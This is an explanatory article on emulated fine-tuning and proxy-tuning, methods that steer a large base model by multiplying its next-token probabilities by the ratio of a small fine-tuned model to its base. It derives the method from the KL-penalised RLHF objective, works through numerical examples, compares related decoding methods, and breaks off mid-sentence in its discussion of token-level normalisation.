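# Separating pre-training knowledge from fine-tuned behaviour by reweighting a language model's output

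## How a language model is trained and how its output can be changed afterwards

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, they train it to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples or judgements so that it behaves in a chosen way, such as answering questions helpfully. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning are two closely related methods for changing what a large model writes without fine-tuning it. They measure how fine-tuning changed a small model's probabilities and apply the same change to the large model's probabilities.

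The interest is partly scientific and partly practical. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if they combined the knowledge a large model gained in pre-training with what a small model gained in fine-tuning, or the reverse. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) came to the same arithmetic because fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it when the owner keeps the model's internals private.

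### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, mostly whole words but also many word fragments. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Different models can split the same sentence into different tokens, which is an obstacle for any method that combines their predictions token by token.

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives it in the standard form:

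$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_t / T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'} / T)}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one. Such a sum is called a normaliser.

Temperature controls how strongly a language model's output is weighted towards the most likely tokens. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 87%, while raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 51%.

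Most of the mathematics is easier with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A token that is certain to come next has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. At a temperature of 1, a token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the normaliser. In the toy example that logarithm is about 2.41, which gives log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between tokens are the same as they were between the logits, because the model subtracts the same amount from each. Adding and subtracting either logits or log-probabilities therefore gives the same probabilities after a final softmax, so it doesn't matter that Mitchell and colleagues write their method in log-probabilities and Liu and colleagues write theirs in logits.

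To write text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling. The program continues until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. In Barolo's illustration, a model given the text "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Instead of sampling from all the tokens, the program can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding), which tends to give repetitive text, or sample only from the most likely few, which excludes the many unlikely ones.

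Welleck, Bertsch and Finlayson (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, survey such procedures and observe that they typically assume access to the logits or next-token probabilities, which is a weaker requirement than access to the model's internals. Someone with this access can change the probabilities before a token is sampled, as emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning do.

The probability of a whole answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as a product, each factor being the probability of one token given everything before it:

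$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the answer they form has a probability of 0.1, the product of the three. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

During pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every position in its training text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The weights (also called parameters) are the millions or billions of numbers inside the model that determine its logits. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* gives 5 to 50 trillion tokens, or more, as a common range for the amount of training text. Pre-training produces a base model, which completes text. If someone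 types an instruction into it, it continues the instruction as if it were the beginning of a document.

Fine-tuning continues the training with other material. Four methods account for most of it, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) and Lambert describe them similarly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of responses to train a separate reward model, which predicts their preferences as a score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a test of whether the answer to a sum is correct.

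Developers now tend to run several of these in sequence. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then about ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

RLHF became prominent through InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that human evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, concludes that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at following a user's intent. If size and fine-tuning improve different things, it may be possible to separate their effects.

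Fine-tuning can move a model a long way from its starting point, and researchers measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is how much higher a log-probability $P$ gives an outcome than $Q$ does, averaged over outcomes drawn from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a base model gives two possible answers 50% each, and fine-tuning shifts them to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is then about 0.37, while that of the base model from the fine-tuned model is about 0.51. Because the order changes the result, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and one has to say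 which distribution comes first.

RLHF also uses the KL divergence. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence from a reference model multiplied by a constant called β. A smaller β lets training move the model further from the reference to increase the reward. Lambert notes that the reference is most often the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model. The penalty is optional, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on checkable answers that did not use one.

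### One prompt, two answers

Lambert shows what fine-tuning changes by comparing how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues with "George W. Bush", then mentions the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a presidential order about faith-based organisations, a deadline under a gambling law, and the year 2009's place in the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 model, outputs that George W. Bush was the president in 2006, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

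Both models produced the fact, but the base model followed it with a string of other facts, as a web page might, because it learned to predict text of that kind. A grader who checked only the first few words would give both models full credit, even though the fine-tuned model's reply was clearly more useful.

A model does not always state the fact so readily. *An AI to follow instructions* (Axios, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when InstructGPT came out. He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were one item in a list on a web page. InstructGPT gave a simple sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures. GPT-3's reply gives no evidence of whether the model had information about the Moon landing.

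### Why it is hard to tell which stage an ability came from

A popular view is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly adds style. The relative size of the two stages gives this view some support. OpenAI described the training of InstructGPT as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pre-train the underlying model.

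But the size of a training budget is weak evidence, because a little training might still teach a model a great deal. Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI revised the fine-tuning of a small model called OLMoE and left most of the pre-training unchanged, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The new recipe may have drawn out abilities the model already had or added new ones, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. Lambert long favoured the first kind of explanation but now expects it to hold mainly for light fine-tuning, because leading developers use a growing share of their computation for reinforcement learning.

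The direct test of what a base model can do would be to prompt it, but the result depends on the prompt. Base models usually need careful prompting before they perform a task at all, while fine-tuned models usually don't. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider any comparison of the two "seriously complicated" by the choice of prompt.

Liu and colleagues gave arithmetic word problems to Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released both as base models and as fine-tuned "chat" models. With 70 billion parameters, the base model solved 9.6% of the problems and the chat model 51.8%. This gap of 42 points may reflect the base model's tendency to answer without working through the problem as much as any arithmetic that the chat model learned in fine-tuning. For example, when they asked a smaller Llama 2 base model what a farmer earns each day from her leftover eggs, it gave a wrong figure of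 16 dollars and showed no working.

Prompts for a base model usually include a few solved problems, so that the model has a pattern to continue. Liu and colleagues decided against this because the Llama 2 chat models struggled to follow the format of such examples. A prompt that helps the base model can thus handicap the fine-tuned one, while a plain question favours the fine-tuned model. It is unclear whether a neutral prompt exists. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prefix intended to put it into an "instruction-following mode", but the judges still preferred InstructGPT. That prefix was not enough, but a better one might be. More generally, an ability that does not appear under one wording of a prompt might appear under another.

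Often no base model is available for comparison. Companies that offer their models only through an online interface do not provide one, so an outsider cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from everything else that distinguishes one company's model from another's (*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, 2026). Research on the effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on developers who publish more. The developers of the Allen Institute's OLMo models and of the Swiss model Apertus released a copy after each stage of fine-tuning, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to follow changes from one stage to the next.

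Even a published base model may have had more than pre-training. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which prepares the model for later training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* compares two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their starting points. The run that began from a midtrained model broke the required output format in 0.03% of its attempts, against 0.34% for the other. The midtrained model had evidently already learned some of the behaviour that one would credit to fine-tuning. If a developer releases a midtrained model as a base model, any comparison with the fine-tuned version will count the effects of midtraining as effects of pre-training.

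Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning let researchers vary pre-training and fine-tuning separately, without searching for the prompt that makes a base model perform best. Both methods leave the models' weights unchanged. At each step, several models compute probabilities for the next token, and a short program multiplies and divides these probabilities and samples a token from the result.

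## The behaviour delta: what fine-tuning changed, written as a ratio of probabilities

Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) multiplies a large base model's probability for an answer by a ratio. The ratio is a small fine-tuned model's probability for the same answer divided by that of the small model before fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues derived this formula from the objective that developers use in RLHF, and the derivation makes it possible to say when EFT would exactly match fine-tuning the large model.

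### Maximising a reward without moving too far

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete answer to it. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a model that chooses answers a policy, so they write the model's probability for the answer as $\pi(y \mid x)$. A reward function $r(x, y)$ gives each answer a score. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty described earlier:

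$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers drawn from the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which in EFT is always the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. This would be true even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

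With the penalty, the best policy is a compromise between getting a high reward and staying close to the base model. Suppose the base model gives each of two answers 50% of the time, the rewards are 2.2 and 0, and β is 1. A policy identical to the base model gets an average reward of 1.1 with no penalty. A policy that always gives the better answer gets 2.2, minus a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 1.51. A policy that gives the better answer 90% of the time gets 1.98, minus a penalty of 0.37, which leaves 1.61, the highest possible.

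The best policy has a simple formula for any reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability of an answer is its base probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divided by the normaliser $Z(x)$, which is the sum of these products over all possible answers. In the example, $\exp(2.2)$ is about 9, so the two products are 4.5 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum gives 90% and 10%. With β at 2 the result would be 75% and 25%, and with β at 0.5, 99% and 1%.

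*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. If one solves the formula for the reward and puts the result back into the objective, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Its score is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.61 in the example.

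Actual training only approximates this optimum. As Korbak and colleagues note, no setting of a model's weights may produce exactly the required probabilities.

### Reading a reward off a fine-tuned model

The formula is hard to use in the forward direction, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ answers of just twenty tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the DPO method of fine-tuning, used it in reverse. They took logarithms and solved for the reward:

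$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so we can drop it. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies all their scores by the same factor, which the normaliser cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that they lead to the same best policy. We can calculate the remaining reward from two models' probabilities.

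Mitchell and colleagues applied this to models that nobody had trained with DPO. Take any fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ and its base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and define the reward as $\beta \log (\pi_{\text{ft}} / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. When one puts this reward into the formula for the best policy, β cancels. The normaliser is the sum of the fine-tuned model's own probabilities, so it equals one. The best policy turns out to be the fine-tuned model itself:

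$$\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The logarithm inside the brackets is the behaviour delta. It equals the log-probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to an answer minus the log-probability that its base model assigns to it. It is positive for answers that fine-tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. It can also be read as an implicit reward, the one that fine-tuning in effect maximised. Because β cancels, Mitchell and colleagues set it to 1.

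The words "as if" are needed because many fine-tuned models were never trained on a reward. Vicuna, one of the models in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, still has an implicit reward, although its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning of a first-generation Llama model on people's conversations with ChatGPT. An implicit reward also depends on the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the model after supervised fine-tuning where one is available, while Mitchell and colleagues use the base model. Because the behaviour delta is measured from the base model, it covers all stages of fine-tuning together.

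The identity proves very little by itself. It divides by a number and then multiplies by the same number, so it holds for any two models that share a vocabulary, whether or not one came from the other. For example, a model of legal contracts can be written as a model of poetry multiplied by a suitable ratio. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) states the point formally: for a given base model, fine-tuned models and suitably normalised rewards correspond one to one.

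Mitchell and colleagues say that the base log-probabilities represent the knowledge from pre-training, and that the behaviour delta captures the abilities gained in fine-tuning. So far, these are only labels for the two terms. If fine-tuning taught a model a new fact, or made it lose an old one, the delta would include that change too. Experiments are needed to determine whether the delta consists mostly of behaviour.

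### Changing the base model

The identity becomes a method when one replaces the base model in front of the exponential and leaves the delta as it was. Let $N$ be the size of the new base model and $M$ the size of the pair that supplies the delta. EFT is then

$$\pi^{N}_{M}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z^{N}_{M}(x)}\,\pi^{N}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi^{M}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{M}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

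The formula needs a normaliser again because the two base models now differ and don't cancel. If $N$ equals $M$, the formula returns the ordinary fine-tuned model. Mitchell and colleagues call the method up-scaling when the base model is larger than the two models in the ratio, and down-scaling when it is smaller. To up-scale Llama 2, for example, one can add the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base model to those of the 7-billion chat model, then subtract those of the 7-billion base model.

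Proxy-tuning is the up-scaling case in logits. If $s$ stands for a model's logits at a given point in the text, the version in Liu and colleagues is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large base}} + s_{\text{small fine-tuned}} - s_{\text{small base}}\big)$$

For a single token, this gives exactly the same probabilities as EFT. Mitchell and colleagues also work one token at a time in practice, so their program approximates the formula for whole answers.

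Chijiwa and colleagues describe changing the base model as keeping the reward in the original objective and replacing the old base model with the new one in the KL penalty. EFT is thus the exact solution to the problem of maximising the small pair's implicit reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the large base model. The doubtful step is the assumption that fine-tuning the large model would amount to solving the same problem.

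Fine-tuning the large model with the same data and procedure would produce a second behaviour delta. EFT reproduces that fine-tuned model exactly if the large and small deltas are equal for every answer, apart from a constant for each prompt. The derivation doesn't imply that they are equal, since each delta measures a change from a different base model.

Chijiwa and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between two base models is at most a small number $\varepsilon$, and the largest exponentiated reward is not too far above the average, then the KL divergence between the two reweighted models is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Under these conditions, a small change of base model has a limited effect. But the theorem doesn't compare the reweighted model with a directly fine-tuned one. It is also least informative where up-scaling is most attractive, since there is no reason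 to use a large base model nearly identical to the small one.

### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate EFT with a question about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris in 1955. The version below uses invented numbers and allows only the answers "1955", "Paris" and "Beijing".

| | 1955 | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
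| Small base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ratio of small fine-tuned to small base | 0.067 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Large base multiplied by the ratio | 0.04 | 0.864 | 0.096 |

Both base models give most of their probability to the year of Yo-Yo Ma's birth, which is correct but doesn't answer the question of where he was born. The large base model gives Paris nine times the probability of Beijing, while the small one gives the two cities equal probabilities. Fine-tuning taught the small model to name a place when someone asks "where", but the model still has no information about which place is right.

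The ratio captures this change. It cuts the year to a fifteenth of its former probability and multiplies both cities by 2.4. As behaviour deltas, these are −2.71 for the year and +0.88 for each city. Applied to the large base model, they give Paris 86.4%, Beijing 9.6% and the year 4%. The large model's odds of nine to one between the cities have survived, because the ratio treats the cities alike. (The products happen to add up to one in this example, so the normaliser has nothing to do.)

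The result is less tidy if fine-tuning also changed the small model's probabilities for the two cities relative to each other. Suppose the small fine-tuned model gives the year 0.04, Paris 0.24 and Beijing 0.72. The ratios are now 0.067, 1.2 and 3.6, and the products are 0.04, 0.432 and 0.144. Dividing the products by their sum, 0.616, gives Paris about 70%, Beijing 23% and the year 6%. Beijing, the wrong city, has more than doubled its share compared with the first case, although the large base model has not changed.

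The odds of Paris against Beijing in the result are the large base model's odds, multiplied by the small fine-tuned model's odds and divided by the small base model's odds. Here that is 9 × 1/3 ÷ 1 = 3, so Paris is still three times as likely as Beijing. Beijing would overtake Paris only if fine-tuning had moved the small model from even odds to more than nine to one in favour of Beijing.

An error that the small model already had before fine-tuning does not cause this kind of harm. If the small base model had already given Paris 0.10 and Beijing 0.30, the same fine-tuned model would yield a ratio of 2.4 for both cities, and the result would again be 86.4% for Paris. The division cancels whatever the two small models have in common, including mistakes, and leaves only what fine-tuning changed. However, the formula includes every change, whether or not it was intended. Fine-tuning a small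 model on answers that contain facts it did not learn in pre-training could well shift its predictions, and EFT would apply that shift to the large model's output.

Fine-tuning is sometimes meant to change which claim a model favours. Liu and colleagues give an example using real logits from three Llama 2 models on the question of who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. The large base model, with 13 billion parameters, gave weight to both the true answer and a conspiracy theory. The small base model favoured the conspiracy theory, and the small chat model favoured the true answer. Adding the difference between the two small models' logits moved the large model towards the true answer, so the delta affected which claim the model favoured and not only the form of its answer.

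The ratios can also overcorrect when the large base model needs less correction than the small one did. If it already gives the year only 10%, with 81% for Paris and 9% for Beijing, the ratios from the table would reduce the year to 0.3%, far below the 4% that fine-tuning produced in the small model. That would be harmless here, but if the behaviour were declining doubtful requests, a large base model that already declined many could end up declining far too many.

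### The same product as a correction to the small model

The formula contains one multiplication and one division, and the order does not matter. Instead of starting from the large base model and applying what fine-tuning changed, one can start from the small fine-tuned model and apply what a larger pre-training run changed:

$$\pi^{N}_{M}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{M}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi^{N}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{M}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

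The sign $\propto$ means "equal after division by a normaliser". The logarithm of the new ratio is the up-scaling delta, the large base model's log-probability minus the small base model's. In the first version of the Yo-Yo Ma example, the ratio is 1 for the year, 1.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Beijing. Multiplying the small fine-tuned model's probabilities of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 by these ratios gives 0.04, 0.864 and 0.096, as before.

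In this form, the small fine-tuned model supplies the right kind of answer, and comparing the base models corrects its choice of city. The year stays at 4% because the two base models assign it the same probability. In the hard case, the same up-scaling delta shifts the small fine-tuned model's odds from three to one for Beijing to three to one for Paris, so the result that looked like damage to the large model's knowledge also considerably improves the small model's guess.

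One grouping is more natural for someone who has a large base model and wants to know how much behaviour it gained, and the other for someone who uses a small chat model and wants to know how much knowledge it gained. Both groupings give the same probabilities, so the mathematics can't show how much credit for a good answer belongs to the large pre-training run or the small fine-tuning run.

### The Bayesian reading

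Korbak and colleagues noticed that the solution to the penalised objective has the form of Bayes' theorem. The theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits the evidence, then normalises to get the posterior probability. In fine-tuning, the base model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the measure of fit, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior.

This account gives a better reason for the KL penalty than caution. The penalty turns the search for the highest reward into an update of the base model's probabilities, so the fine-tuned model still produces varied and fluent text. Korbak and colleagues describe their account as preliminary, and it does not explain some regularities, such as how reward grows with KL divergence during training.

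The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target, which is the posterior, from the method used to reach it. Fine-tuning approximates the posterior by adjusting a model's weights, while a method that works during text generation leaves the weights unchanged and tries to draw samples from the posterior directly. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't express what people want, or the method may approximate the target poorly.

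EFT in effect combines the small pair's evidence with a different prior. Similarly, a doctor who knows how far a test result changed a colleague's opinion about a patient can apply the same change to her own opinion, even if she started with a different one. But she has to trust that the colleague interpreted the test correctly. EFT infers the evidence entirely by dividing the small model's posterior by its prior, so any peculiarity in how that model responded to its training data becomes part of the evidence. In the hard case, for example, the small model's unfounded move towards Beijing counted against Paris.

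### What the related methods divide by what

Several other methods multiply and divide the probabilities of language models. They look alike on paper and differ in which distributions they compare.

EFT's closest relative is older. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop a language model from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and another on about 160,000 toxic ones. They called the first copy the expert and the second the anti-expert, and combined them with an untouched base model:

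$$p \propto p_{\text{base}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{anti-expert}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α sets the strength of the correction, and DExperts uses α = 2. EFT and proxy-tuning use the same formula with α = 1, but their denominator is the base model that was fine-tuned to produce the numerator. In DExperts, both models in the ratio were fine-tuned, one on non-toxic online comments and the other on toxic ones. Both learned the style of online comments, so that style cancels and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

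Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the comparison between the two models. In 25 attempts per harmless prompt, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. The non-toxic expert alone did so for 46%, and the full combination for 13%. Liu and colleagues also tried using the base model in place of the separate expert. This version produced a toxic continuation for 19% of prompts, and its text was noticeably less fluent.

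The size of the experts made little difference. A pair built on GPT-2 Small steered GPT-2 Large as well as a pair built on GPT-2 Large did, with a figure of 12%. This was early evidence that a ratio measured on small models can work on a larger one, but it covered only one fairly superficial property of text. Recognising an insult probably takes less capacity than most of what developers want from fine-tuning.

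Contrastive decoding uses a large and a small base model, neither of them fine-tuned. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) divided the large model's probability by the small model's and searched for the text with the highest ratio. Small models repeat themselves and drift off the subject more than large ones, so text that is much more probable under the large model tends to avoid these faults. The logarithm of this ratio is the up-scaling delta. In the proxy-tuning paper, Liu and colleagues point out that their method can be seen as contrastive decoding applied to a small fine-tuned model.

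Li and colleagues show two weaknesses of using a ratio alone, rather than to multiply a third model's probabilities. In one context, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, so "NetMessage" got a higher contrastive score than the sensible continuations. The second half of the word "unicorn" has the opposite problem. After "unic", both models give the correct token a probability of about 99%, so the ratio is close to one and the token gets a low score. Li and colleagues dealt with both cases by considering only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability that the large model gives its most likely token.

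EFT is less prone to these failures because it uses the ratio only to adjust another model's probabilities. If fine-tuning left the small model's probability for "NetMessage" unchanged, the product is the large base model's probability of three in a billion. For the end of "unicorn", a ratio close to one barely changes the large base model's probability, which was already high. A token can still end up with too high a probability if fine-tuning multiplied its probability in the small model by an enormous factor, and such a large factor is more likely to be noise when the probabilities are tiny.

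*Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced context-aware decoding for cases in which a user supplies a document and wants an answer that agrees with it. The method divides the model's probability for each word given the document by the same model's probability without it, raises the ratio to a power, and multiplies the result by the probability given the document. This favours words that the document made much more likely over words that the model would have produced from memory. The ratio measures the effect of the document, whereas the behaviour delta measures the effect of fine-tuning.

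*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a separate reward model instead of a ratio of language models. The reward model, a modified GPT-2 Small, is trained to predict how much of a desired property a text has. At every step, it scores the text with each of several candidate tokens added, and the program adjusts the tokens' probabilities accordingly. Somebody has to label examples and train the reward model first. Mitchell and colleagues count it as an advantage of EFT that existing pairs of base and fine-tuned models provide a reward without further training.

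| Method | Starting probabilities | Numerator of the ratio | Denominator of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFT (up-scaling) and proxy-tuning | Large base model | Small fine-tuned model | Small base model |
| DExperts | Base model | Model fine-tuned on wanted text | Model fine-tuned on unwanted text |
| Contrastive decoding | None | Large base model | Small base model |
| Context-aware decoding | Model with the document | Same model with the document | Same model without it |
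| Reward-augmented decoding | Any language model | Score from a trained reward model | None |

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) traces this arithmetic through several fields, including image generation, and concludes that researchers have repeatedly rediscovered it under new names. The paper's method divides the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the base model's, as EFT does, but then multiplies the fine-tuned model's probabilities by that ratio. This exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning and makes them easier to find.

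### Two routes to the same equation

EFT and proxy-tuning came out of different lines of research. Mitchell and all his co-authors on EFT had also worked on DPO, and they arrived at the ratio by treating it as a reward. The first version of their paper, from October 2023, compares EFT with contrastive decoding and reward-augmented decoding but does not mention DExperts. The 2024 conference version names DExperts as the most similar earlier work. Alisa Liu, the first author of the proxy-tuning paper, had also led the work on DExperts, and proxy-tuning keeps the DExperts equation but changes the models in it. Liu and colleagues describe EFT as contemporary work that uses the same equation.

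Mitchell and colleagues were comparing what the two stages of training contribute, so they used the formula for both up-scaling and down-scaling. Down-scaling has little practical use, because anyone who can do it already has the large fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues wanted a substitute for fine-tuning a large model, so they used only up-scaling and compared the results on standard benchmarks with those of models that had been fine-tuned directly.

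## Reweighting one token at a time is not the same as reweighting whole answers

The EFT formula covers complete answers, and its normaliser is a sum over far too many of them to compute. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the same multiplication and division to each token's probability, and normalise over the vocabulary before drawing the token:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid s_t) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi^{N}_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi^{M}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^{M}_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

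Here $y_t$ is the next token, $s_t$ is the prompt together with the part of the answer already written, and $Z_t$ is the normaliser for the current step. Proxy-tuning also normalises at every step. How closely the result matches the whole-answer formula depends on how the two base models differ.

### What an exact program would need to know

Some openings lead the large base model towards text that fine-tuning discouraged. The exact formula makes these openings less likely from the start, so the program has to account for how each answer might continue before it draws the first token. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that, for any reward on complete answers, the correct adjustment to a token's logit is the logarithm of a normaliser taken over everything that could follow that token.

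For EFT, this means multiplying each token's score by an additional look-ahead factor, which is the average of the small pair's ratio over every way the large base model could finish the answer, with each continuation weighted by its probability. This factor is nearly as hard to compute as the normaliser for whole answers, because it covers every continuation of each candidate token.

The problem affects every method that applies a whole-answer reward token by token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for helpfulness with a penalty for harm. It claims an exact interpretation of the result only for methods that score complete answers, and calls the token-level versions heuristics.

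### A two-token example

Suppose every answer has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is C or D. All three models give A and B 50% each. After B, they also give C and D 50% each. After A, the large base model gives C 90%, the small base model gives it 50%, and the small fine-tuned model gives it 10%. So after A, the large base model usually writes C, which fine-tuning made much less likely in the small model.

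Reweighting token by token starts with a ratio of 1 for both A and B, so each keeps its 50%. After A, the ratio is 0.2 for C and 1.8 for D. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for C and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 for D, and dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives C and D 50% each. All four answers end up equally likely.

The whole-answer formula multiplies the large base model's probability for each complete answer by the ratio for that answer, and normalises once.

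| Answer | Large base model | Ratio | Product | Whole-answer result | Token-by-token result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 13.2% | 25% |
| A, D | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 13.2% | 25% |
| B, C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 36.8% | 25% |
| B, D | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 36.8% | 25% |

The products add up to 0.68, and answers that begin with A account for 0.18 of that, or 26.5%. Both procedures make C and D equally likely after A, and differ only in how often they begin an answer with A.

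The missing information is the 0.36 by which the token-by-token procedure divided after A. That division restored the probabilities to a total of one and so erased the evidence that A had led somewhere bad. In general, an answer's unnormalised score in the whole-answer formula equals its token-by-token probability multiplied by all the per-step normalisers along the way:

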